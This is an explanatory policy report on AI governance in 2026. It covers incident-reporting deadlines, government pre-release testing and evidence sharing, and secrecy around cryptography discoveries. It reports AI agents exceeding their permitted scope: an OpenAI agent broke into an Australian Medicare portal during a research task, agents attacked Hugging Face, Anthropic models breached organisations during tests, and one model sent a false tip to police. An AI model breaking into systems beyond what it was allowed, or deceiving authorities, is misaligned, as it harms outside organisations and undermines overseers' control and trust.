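The same kind of calculation shows that such a quotation can prove little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that CAISI had no serious reservations about a set of safeguards. If it had none, there is a 95% chance that its comments included a favourable phrase the developer could quote. If it did have reservations, the chance might still be 60%, since testers often praise one thing and criticise another. The quotation then raises the reader's estimate from 50% to about 61%. The whole assessment would be much stronger evidence, because the developer would not have chosen which parts to show.

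Claims of government approval need the same care. A developer may say that officials "tested" its model, "reviewed" it or did not object to its release, and a customer may mistake any of these for an endorsement. The developer could prevent this by stating which version the officials tested, for how long and with which safeguards, and whether any of their findings were unresolved at release. The agency would need permission to correct a false statement. Like Cloudflare in December, CAISI has seen the evidence but can't easily discuss it while its reports are on hold.

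Failed attacks are also evidence, but developers seldom describe them in detail. A claim that nobody broke a safeguard in thousands of hours might mean that specialists tried a thousand different ideas, or that many people tried the same few. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, has urged AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attacks on encryption. Without this information, he argues, people may abandon sound methods. The opposite error is more likely with safeguards, where customers may trust a filter that nobody has seriously attacked.

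### The cryptography assessment of December 2026

After the accord meeting on December 3, 2026, the White House said that officials and companies had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret.

The assessment came from a joint statement that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA, and CISA had issued a day earlier, on December 2. The agencies said they had reached it "in consultation with these technology companies", meaning those that had made the discoveries. They did not name the companies or the type of cryptography affected.

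Many people confused these discoveries with another that Anthropic had published on November 30. An internal Claude research model had helped find a new attack on lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the standards that NIST has chosen to replace today's encryption, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on these problems being hard to solve. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption now in use. The two standards belong to *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum attacks.

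Outsiders could check this work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the two standards, far more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 steps would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage as each structured part of the problem grows, but the two standards keep those parts at a fixed size and add more of them for extra security. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

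The weaknesses behind the government's statement are in cryptography in use today. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name an algorithm, say what an attack would cost or publish their methods.

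Until then, independent experts could only guess. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a faster attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. He said the first would be "fairly serious" if efficient in practice, and that nothing public made any of the three more or less plausible. The companies' statement appears to rule out better error correction, which would not be a weakness in the cryptography itself, but it leaves the other two open.

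Several organisations have endorsed the warning or the assessment, but the public can't treat their endorsements as independent checks. The White House repeated the agencies' words. Eight technology companies supported the government's advice to upgrade, and two of them had made the discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closest to an outside opinion. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" and posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. He may have been relying on his own experts' analysis or on the NSA's.

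The two companies could also corroborate each other if they found the same weakness independently, but they have stated only that each found weaknesses.

The assessment's wording leaves room for a threat that is immediate but not widespread, such as a foreign intelligence service being able to read a few valuable messages today, or one that is widespread but not immediate, such as criminals being able to break into ordinary accounts in two years. Whitehouse went further than the agencies by saying there was no immediate threat at all. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, so messages that are safe today may not stay secret.

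The parties' actions give some further evidence, because rushed upgrades cost money. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aim to finish by the first half of 2027. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and published guidance telling them to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. As Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds*, the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods, and it accepts larger versions of established ones as a stopgap. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. These actions suggest that the people who know the details are more worried about the next few years than the next few weeks, though the NCSC may just need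 longer to change its deadline.

The case for keeping the methods secret is strong because replacing cryptography takes years, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. But the methods may not stay secret that long. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a foreign developer might find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

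Secrecy also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumours spread, bitcoin fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) argues that everyone should have waited patiently for Anthropic's disclosure. That was good advice for the lattice papers, which came out within days with an independent review, but it is harder to follow for the other weaknesses because nobody has promised a publication date.

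A review like CIRG's could help here without revealing the methods. A few cryptographers with clearances could examine the evidence and publish a paragraph on whether they agree with the government's assessment. No such review appears to have been published. Just before the lattice papers came out, two Democratic members of the House, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The briefing would let Congress question the people who made the assessment, but the members couldn't tell voters much of what they heard.

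Reviewers could also check how the companies handled the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and the government has confirmed that companies disclosed them. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long they took to report them.

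## Reporting problems found after release

Nobody has required Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose the dates of their cryptographic discoveries. But lawmakers have set deadlines for telling the authorities about some other problems, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. California's deadlines are already in force, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union requires reports "without undue delay" and leaves the exact deadlines to a voluntary code.

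### What developers must report

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Under the statute, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, although Brookings describes it as going to the Office of Emergency Services.

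New York's RAISE Act follows California's definitions closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who gets the report | Confidentiality |
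|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
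| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

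The American definitions are narrower than they sound. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of what SB 53 covers, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or leads to catastrophic harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer would probably have nothing to report in California if its agent broke into a hospital's payroll system and copied every salary, but it would have to report the incident if the agent disabled the hospital's admissions system and a patient died as a result.

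The report can be very brief. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official could learn from such a report that something serious had happened, but an engineer at another company probably couldn't use it to check for the same problem.

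Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, according to the bill text published by Sidley. A company could therefore report that an AI agent had entered its network even if the agent's developer didn't. California has a separate confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Illinois's SB 315 will add outside audits. An auditor who can read a developer's logs may find an incident that the developer missed or decided not to report, whereas California's emergency office mostly relies on others to report incidents.

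### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A reporting law that covers only products on sale would not cover this breach, even though the agent harmed an outsider.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It then got into an old Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

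OpenAI told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government started its own forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details. He called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

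OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of its models' past behaviour, which it started after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 11, but the company did not write to Services Australia until September 10, Australian time.

News reports usually give the delay as 84 days, from June 18 to September 10. That count mixes an American date with an Australian one, because it was already June 19 in Australia when the agent got in. The delay was 83 days on either country's calendar. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and it took another 29 days to send the notice.

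OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email arrived, including a weekend, helped by OpenAI having told it where to look. OpenAI could have sent the same short warning in August while it continued investigating.

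The email was more useful than its reception suggests. OpenAI described what the model had done, listed what it had found no evidence of, and offered to brief Services Australia's security staff. But it sent the email to a public address for reports of security flaws, which the agency checked once a day, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

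The government was slow too. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese announced it on September 24, two weeks after the email. His staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it first.

### When each deadline would have passed

Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament in October that whether to report was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The table shows what would have happened under each set of rules if OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 11, US time.

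| Rule | Deadline | Whether the breach would have counted |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 26 | Probably not, because it injured no one |
| New York, 72 hours (not yet in force) | August 14 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 16 | Doubtful, because the agent was internal and the portal was Australian |
| Australia's proposal | "Rapidly", with no number of days yet | Very likely |

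A report by the earliest of these dates would have saved Australia 26 days, but the existing American laws probably would not have applied. Even if they had, the report would have gone to state officials in California or New York. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies as bodies that may receive a report from California's officials, but not foreign governments.

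The California deadline also depends on what "discovery" means. It was August 26 if OpenAI discovered the breach when an analyst first flagged it, but the reporting period might have started in September if discovery came only after OpenAI had finished checking the facts. New York's wording is better because the reporting period also starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. The developer can send a short first report at that point and correct it later.

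None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A deadline that starts on discovery may discourage a developer from searching its old logs, because it must report each incident it finds. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this was why OpenAI could tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

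### The Rapid Review and OpenAI's answer

In September, Albanese's government ordered a "rapid review" of the breach, and on November 10 it published the review's 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all of them but kept the report itself secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The review's findings are known only through ministers' remarks. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place".

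Outsiders have reason to be cautious about that finding. The prime minister's department ran the review with several other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. These agencies knew the systems best, but they were judging their own work. Services Australia doesn't appear to have noticed the agent before OpenAI wrote to the agency.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the government's documents, gives the wording of three recommendations that bear on reporting:

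- Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Misaligned behaviour here means acting against the developer's intentions.
- Under recommendation 4, it should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that disclose them.
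- Under recommendation 8, officials should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

The ministers also want better information sharing during AI incidents and closer contact with frontier developers. The government went further than recommendation 3 on the day it published the list, announcing that it would make rapid notification compulsory and create a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties".

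The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes five other proposed duties. Frontier developers would have to keep security controls in place during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt to new standards. The government has not defined a frontier company, an incident, or "rapidly".

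These details will determine whether a second Medicare breach would be reportable. Australia could include it by making any unauthorised access to an outside system reportable, even if no one is harmed. That would produce many more reports than California's definition, and the new regulator would need enough specialists to read them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the plan's independent testers and investigators will come from.

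In September, a minister hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year, but Reuters reported in November that the government planned to introduce them in 2027. A parliamentary committee on AI made 46 recommendations in late November, and draft laws are expected in early 2027, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). When a reporter asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

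OpenAI has largely accepted the criticism. On September 29 it published an apology, saying it "should have handled our response better". Kwon told the committee in October that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. That support is easier to promise before the government has chosen a deadline, but a clear rule would also help developers by settling how quickly they must disclose.

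### How the other incidents came to light

The Hugging Face attack became public much faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, along with outside reports by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days and had not yet told Australia.

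On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

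TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, also describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia. The tip went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time until the public knew |
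|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected and disclosed it | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI found it in old logs and told Services Australia | About 14 weeks |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed it | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| False tip to police, July 18 | It went undetected until late September | At least 72 days |
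| Gemini breach, May | Google confirmed it | About 4 months |

The times are not perfectly comparable, because Hugging Face knew only that someone had attacked it, while the developers also had to work out what their models had done. But the difference between three days and several months is too large for this to fully explain. A victim that notices an attack can warn others immediately and investigate the cause later. It is less clear whom Anthropic and Google told first. UK AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its July accident, which was short by comparison.

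Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, by the TechRadar author's count. About half reached an outside party. The author thinks the true total is probably over 80, but that figure is a personal tally, and Mitiga sells services to potential victims. The number may also reflect which companies searched their logs more than whose agents behaved worst. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

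Companies can also lose evidence during a long delay. A company that deletes its network logs after 60 days would have had none left from June when OpenAI wrote in September, and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its own model had done. For this reason, the TechRadar article recommends that companies keep security logs longer and store them where an agent can't alter them. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are not written for the organisations that agents break into.

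### Whether to shield reports from enforcement

Recommendation 4 would extend "limited use" protection, which Australia already applies to cyber incidents. It restricts how officials can use information that a company volunteers about an incident in later action against that company. In October, the parliamentary committee on AI recommended expanding the protection to cover disclosures by frontier developers, but the government did not mention it when it announced the new duties, Piper Alderman noted. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report on time.

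The argument for protection is that a developer often knows about an incident before anyone else. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network and the developer faces a $10 million fine. If the developer keeps quiet, the company has a 20% chance of noticing anyway. Silence then costs the developer $2 million on average, while reporting costs it the full $10 million.

An extra fine for hiding the incident would have to exceed $40 million to make hiding it more expensive than reporting it. Alternatively, the government could reduce the fine for self-reported incidents to less than $2 million. It could also halve the fine for developers that report and impose an extra fine of just over $15 million on those that don't. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is probably too small to deter a large developer.

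Real developers have other reasons to report. An employee may leak the story, and customers may forgive a breach more readily than a cover-up. But in the Medicare case, it seems unlikely that anyone outside OpenAI would have noticed. Outsiders are even less likely to notice a near miss, which does them no harm, so protection probably does the most good there.

The main argument against protection is that developers may escape responsibility for harm they could have prevented. A company could report a breach on the last permitted day and then claim that officials can't use the facts against it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines work even now, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people who run these companies to be criminally liable.

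Australia's recommendations 4 and 8 may work against each other, because a manager who might face prosecution has more reason to hide an incident than one whose company might pay a fine. The government could reduce the conflict by treating a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps, and by reserving criminal charges for recklessness or concealment.

It also helps to bar regulators from using a developer's own report to fine it, while still letting them act on the victim's logs or on evidence from their own investigations. The victim could still sue. American aviation has a similar compromise. A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

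If Australia made protection conditional on reporting within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would not have qualified in the Medicare case. That outcome seems right, because OpenAI gave notice more than three weeks after the deadline would have passed. Protection also wouldn't have made much difference to the police. According to HeadTopics, they told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

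Keeping incident reports secret is separate from limiting how officials can use them. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but SB 53 does not stop the state from using them to enforce the law. A regulator could instead limit how officials use the full report but publish a short summary of each incident, so that other developers could check their own models for the same problem. California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but it will combine and anonymise the incidents. Australians know about the unread email and the nine-day delay only because a senator asked for the documents and the government released them.

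### Employees who report

Employees may know about an incident weeks before their company is ready to disclose it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers one may be less protected.

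Britain does not require AI incidents and near misses to be reported, and it does not adequately protect whistleblowers, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Former employees told the committee that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. For example, an employee may stay silent to avoid losing valuable shares, even if the law protects her job.

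Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to be "quick to report incidents", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The government's planned cybersecurity law will require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers. In a case like the Medicare breach, the duty to report would have fallen on an organisation that did not know about the attack, rather than on the developer, which did.

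## Sharing evidence with several governments

None of the reporting laws in force in 2026 clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because those laws serve the governments that wrote them. Pre-release reviews have a similar problem. A developer can offer a model in dozens of countries on the same day, but early access, classified tests and legal powers belong to individual governments. If American testers find that a model can break into the controllers of a water plant, plants in Britain and Japan may be just as exposed, but the British and Japanese governments may not hear about it until the model is on sale.

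### What the developer has to choose

The developer has to start by deciding which government sees the model first. Suppose a model is ready on March 1 and goes to customers on March 31. If American and British testers start together, each has 30 days. If the British wait for the Americans to finish 20 days of testing, the British have 10 days. Some tests take longer than that. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on the hardest British simulation took almost 43 hours, so ten such attempts would take nearly 18 days one after another. The British testers can run several at once, but that requires more computers and more staff to monitor the attempts.

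The developer also has to settle whether one government may pass its results to another. It can agree in advance that unclassified findings may go to named foreign institutes. This doesn't help if an agency classifies its findings, because the agency then decides who sees them. Even a government that receives a classified finding may be unable to discuss it, as when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre referred questions about the December cryptography discoveries to the NSA.

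The developer has to choose which version of a model each government tests. Suppose CAISI tests a model with its safeguards off and reports that it wrote a working attack program, while UK AISI tests the finished product and reports that it refused. Both reports are right, but a minister who reads only one will misjudge the danger. The developer can prevent this by giving both teams both versions, although export controls may require a licence before foreign testers can use the version without safeguards.

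### How the American and British institutes tested together

In 2024, British testers sometimes got access to a model before their American counterparts. Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before the June release, two months before the company signed its agreement with the American institute. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute planned to work with the British one when giving safety feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

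The American and British institutes each tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published their results together in December 2024. The American team gave o1 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model, and did especially well on cryptography. The British team used a different set that included private challenges, which were a useful check because a model is less likely to have seen their answers during training.

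The institutes still worked together in 2026 to assess Kimi K3, but they could download that model without asking a developer or another government for early access.

### The American request of September 2026

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The company did not explain why. It described the model in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

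A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the developers shared their models with partners, and also "because they're American companies".

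The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Because officials of both governments described the request, it is well supported for a story based on unnamed people. But neither government appears to have published the request's wording, so outsiders can't tell how long the British were supposed to wait or what would happen if American testers found a problem.

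Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The British government did not criticise the request. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, it said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks of AI that "no country can tackle them alone".

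The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but still received some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. The table combines his account with other reports.

| Model | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Received it for safety testing |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Tested its safeguards before launch |
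| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested it before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Did not receive it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | Reportedly did not receive them before release, but neither company confirmed this |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Had tested it by December 1, possibly after release |

The three models of September 22 are the least certain cases. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked them to the White House's request and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute that month. Neither company had answered his questions when he published.

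The American official had also said that testing first was existing policy for all new frontier models. Britain's early access to Astra is consistent with this, because the US government also reviewed Astra and may have done so first. But Britain had lost access to one developer's best model while keeping access to another's, which suggests that officials applied the policy unevenly or that the companies understood it differently.

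The same White House office was one of two behind June's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the organisations on their lists of early partners, two people told CNBC, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but a developer that shared a model with the British anyway would have risked annoying the officials who approved its partners.

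### The reversal in October

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed in a speech the next day that the institute would keep its early access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles.

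The public account of the reversal comes almost entirely from the British side. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear whether British testers can now start at the same time as the Americans or still have to wait a few days. Narayan said he was "very confident" that they could test the latest generation of models, but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

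Some evidence suggests that access has continued. On December 1, UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and said it planned to run the same simulation with other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute clearly has a working relationship with OpenAI, but it doesn't appear to have published any results for Mythos 5.1, so it is harder to tell whether its access to Anthropic's restricted models has returned.

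### The case for testing at home first

The American official had a serious security argument for seeing new models first. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that runs much of the American power grid. Until someone repairs the flaw, every additional person who can use the model might find it and leak it. An ally's intelligence agency might even want to keep the flaw secret and use it. If American officials see the model first, they can start the repairs before anyone abroad has the model.

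The home government also has more control if something goes wrong. It can question the developer's staff, use classified intelligence in its tests and restrict the product, as happened to Anthropic in June. The government has much less control over a laboratory in London.

In July, UK AISI's test agents accidentally acted on the live internet. A government might reasonably want to understand a new model before others connect it to the internet, and this accident gives the Americans another argument for doing so, although no official is known to have used it. But Irregular, a private tester for an American developer, also had an accident, so the lesson is probably to require safer test systems wherever the testers are.

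These arguments support giving American testers a short head start, and perhaps a longer one if a model has already found flaws in critical systems. They are much weaker reasons for making allies wait until release. Repairs can take months, so waiting until every American system is secure could shut allies out completely. Britain may also need to fix the same software, or the company that can fix it may be based there.

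### What a second government adds

UK AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI and experience building difficult simulated networks. If a developer withholds a model from UK AISI, CAISI can't easily replace that expertise in the few weeks before a release.

A second team is also likely to catch problems that the first one misses. Suppose, for example, that each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious flaw.

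| Arrangement | Chance that at least one team finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Only the American team tests | 60% |
| Both teams test for the full period | 84% |
| The British team starts late and has only a 30% chance | 72% |

In this example, making the British wait loses half the benefit of including them. The calculation assumes that the two teams' results are independent. If the teams use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second team will add less. The two institutes should therefore share their findings but keep some of their methods different.

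The public would lose evidence as well, because CAISI's reports are on hold. If only American testers see a model before release, customers may have to rely on the developer's description of it. A foreign institute also has less reason to protect an American company's reputation, although Britain is not completely neutral because it wants investment from these companies.

A better arrangement would let both institutes start on the same day. They could agree to report any flaw in American infrastructure to CISA immediately and keep it secret until it is fixed. The United States would then get the early warning it wants, and the developer would get two sets of results in the same 30 days.

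### What the European Commission can demand

UK AISI depends on developers' consent, but the European Commission has legal powers over them. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can use its powers in stages:

- **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information that it needs to check compliance. It must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.
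- **Testing.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- **Restrictions.** Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing to answer a binding request or for giving a misleading answer. A developer can decline a request in a letter from UK AISI without breaking any law.

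These powers do not require a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model in Europe, and a developer that keeps a model out of Europe can probably avoid most of the Commission's demands. For example, the Commission would have had little power over Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests or the answers, so the public may learn little about a model even from the first binding requests. Other governments may learn more, because the Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an agreement with them to protect that information.

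American secrecy rules could keep a developer from fully answering a request from the Commission. Suppose the Commission asks for every test result on a model's hacking abilities, and one result is in a classified American report. The developer might break American law by including that result, but its answer would be incomplete without it. A request limited to the developer's own tests would avoid the conflict, but the Commission might then miss the most worrying finding. The two governments would have to settle this, because the developer can't declassify the report.

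### The Paris call of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first version of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also included the Japanese company Sakana AI, and neither government explained the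 difference.

The signatories made several promises that would help governments share evidence:

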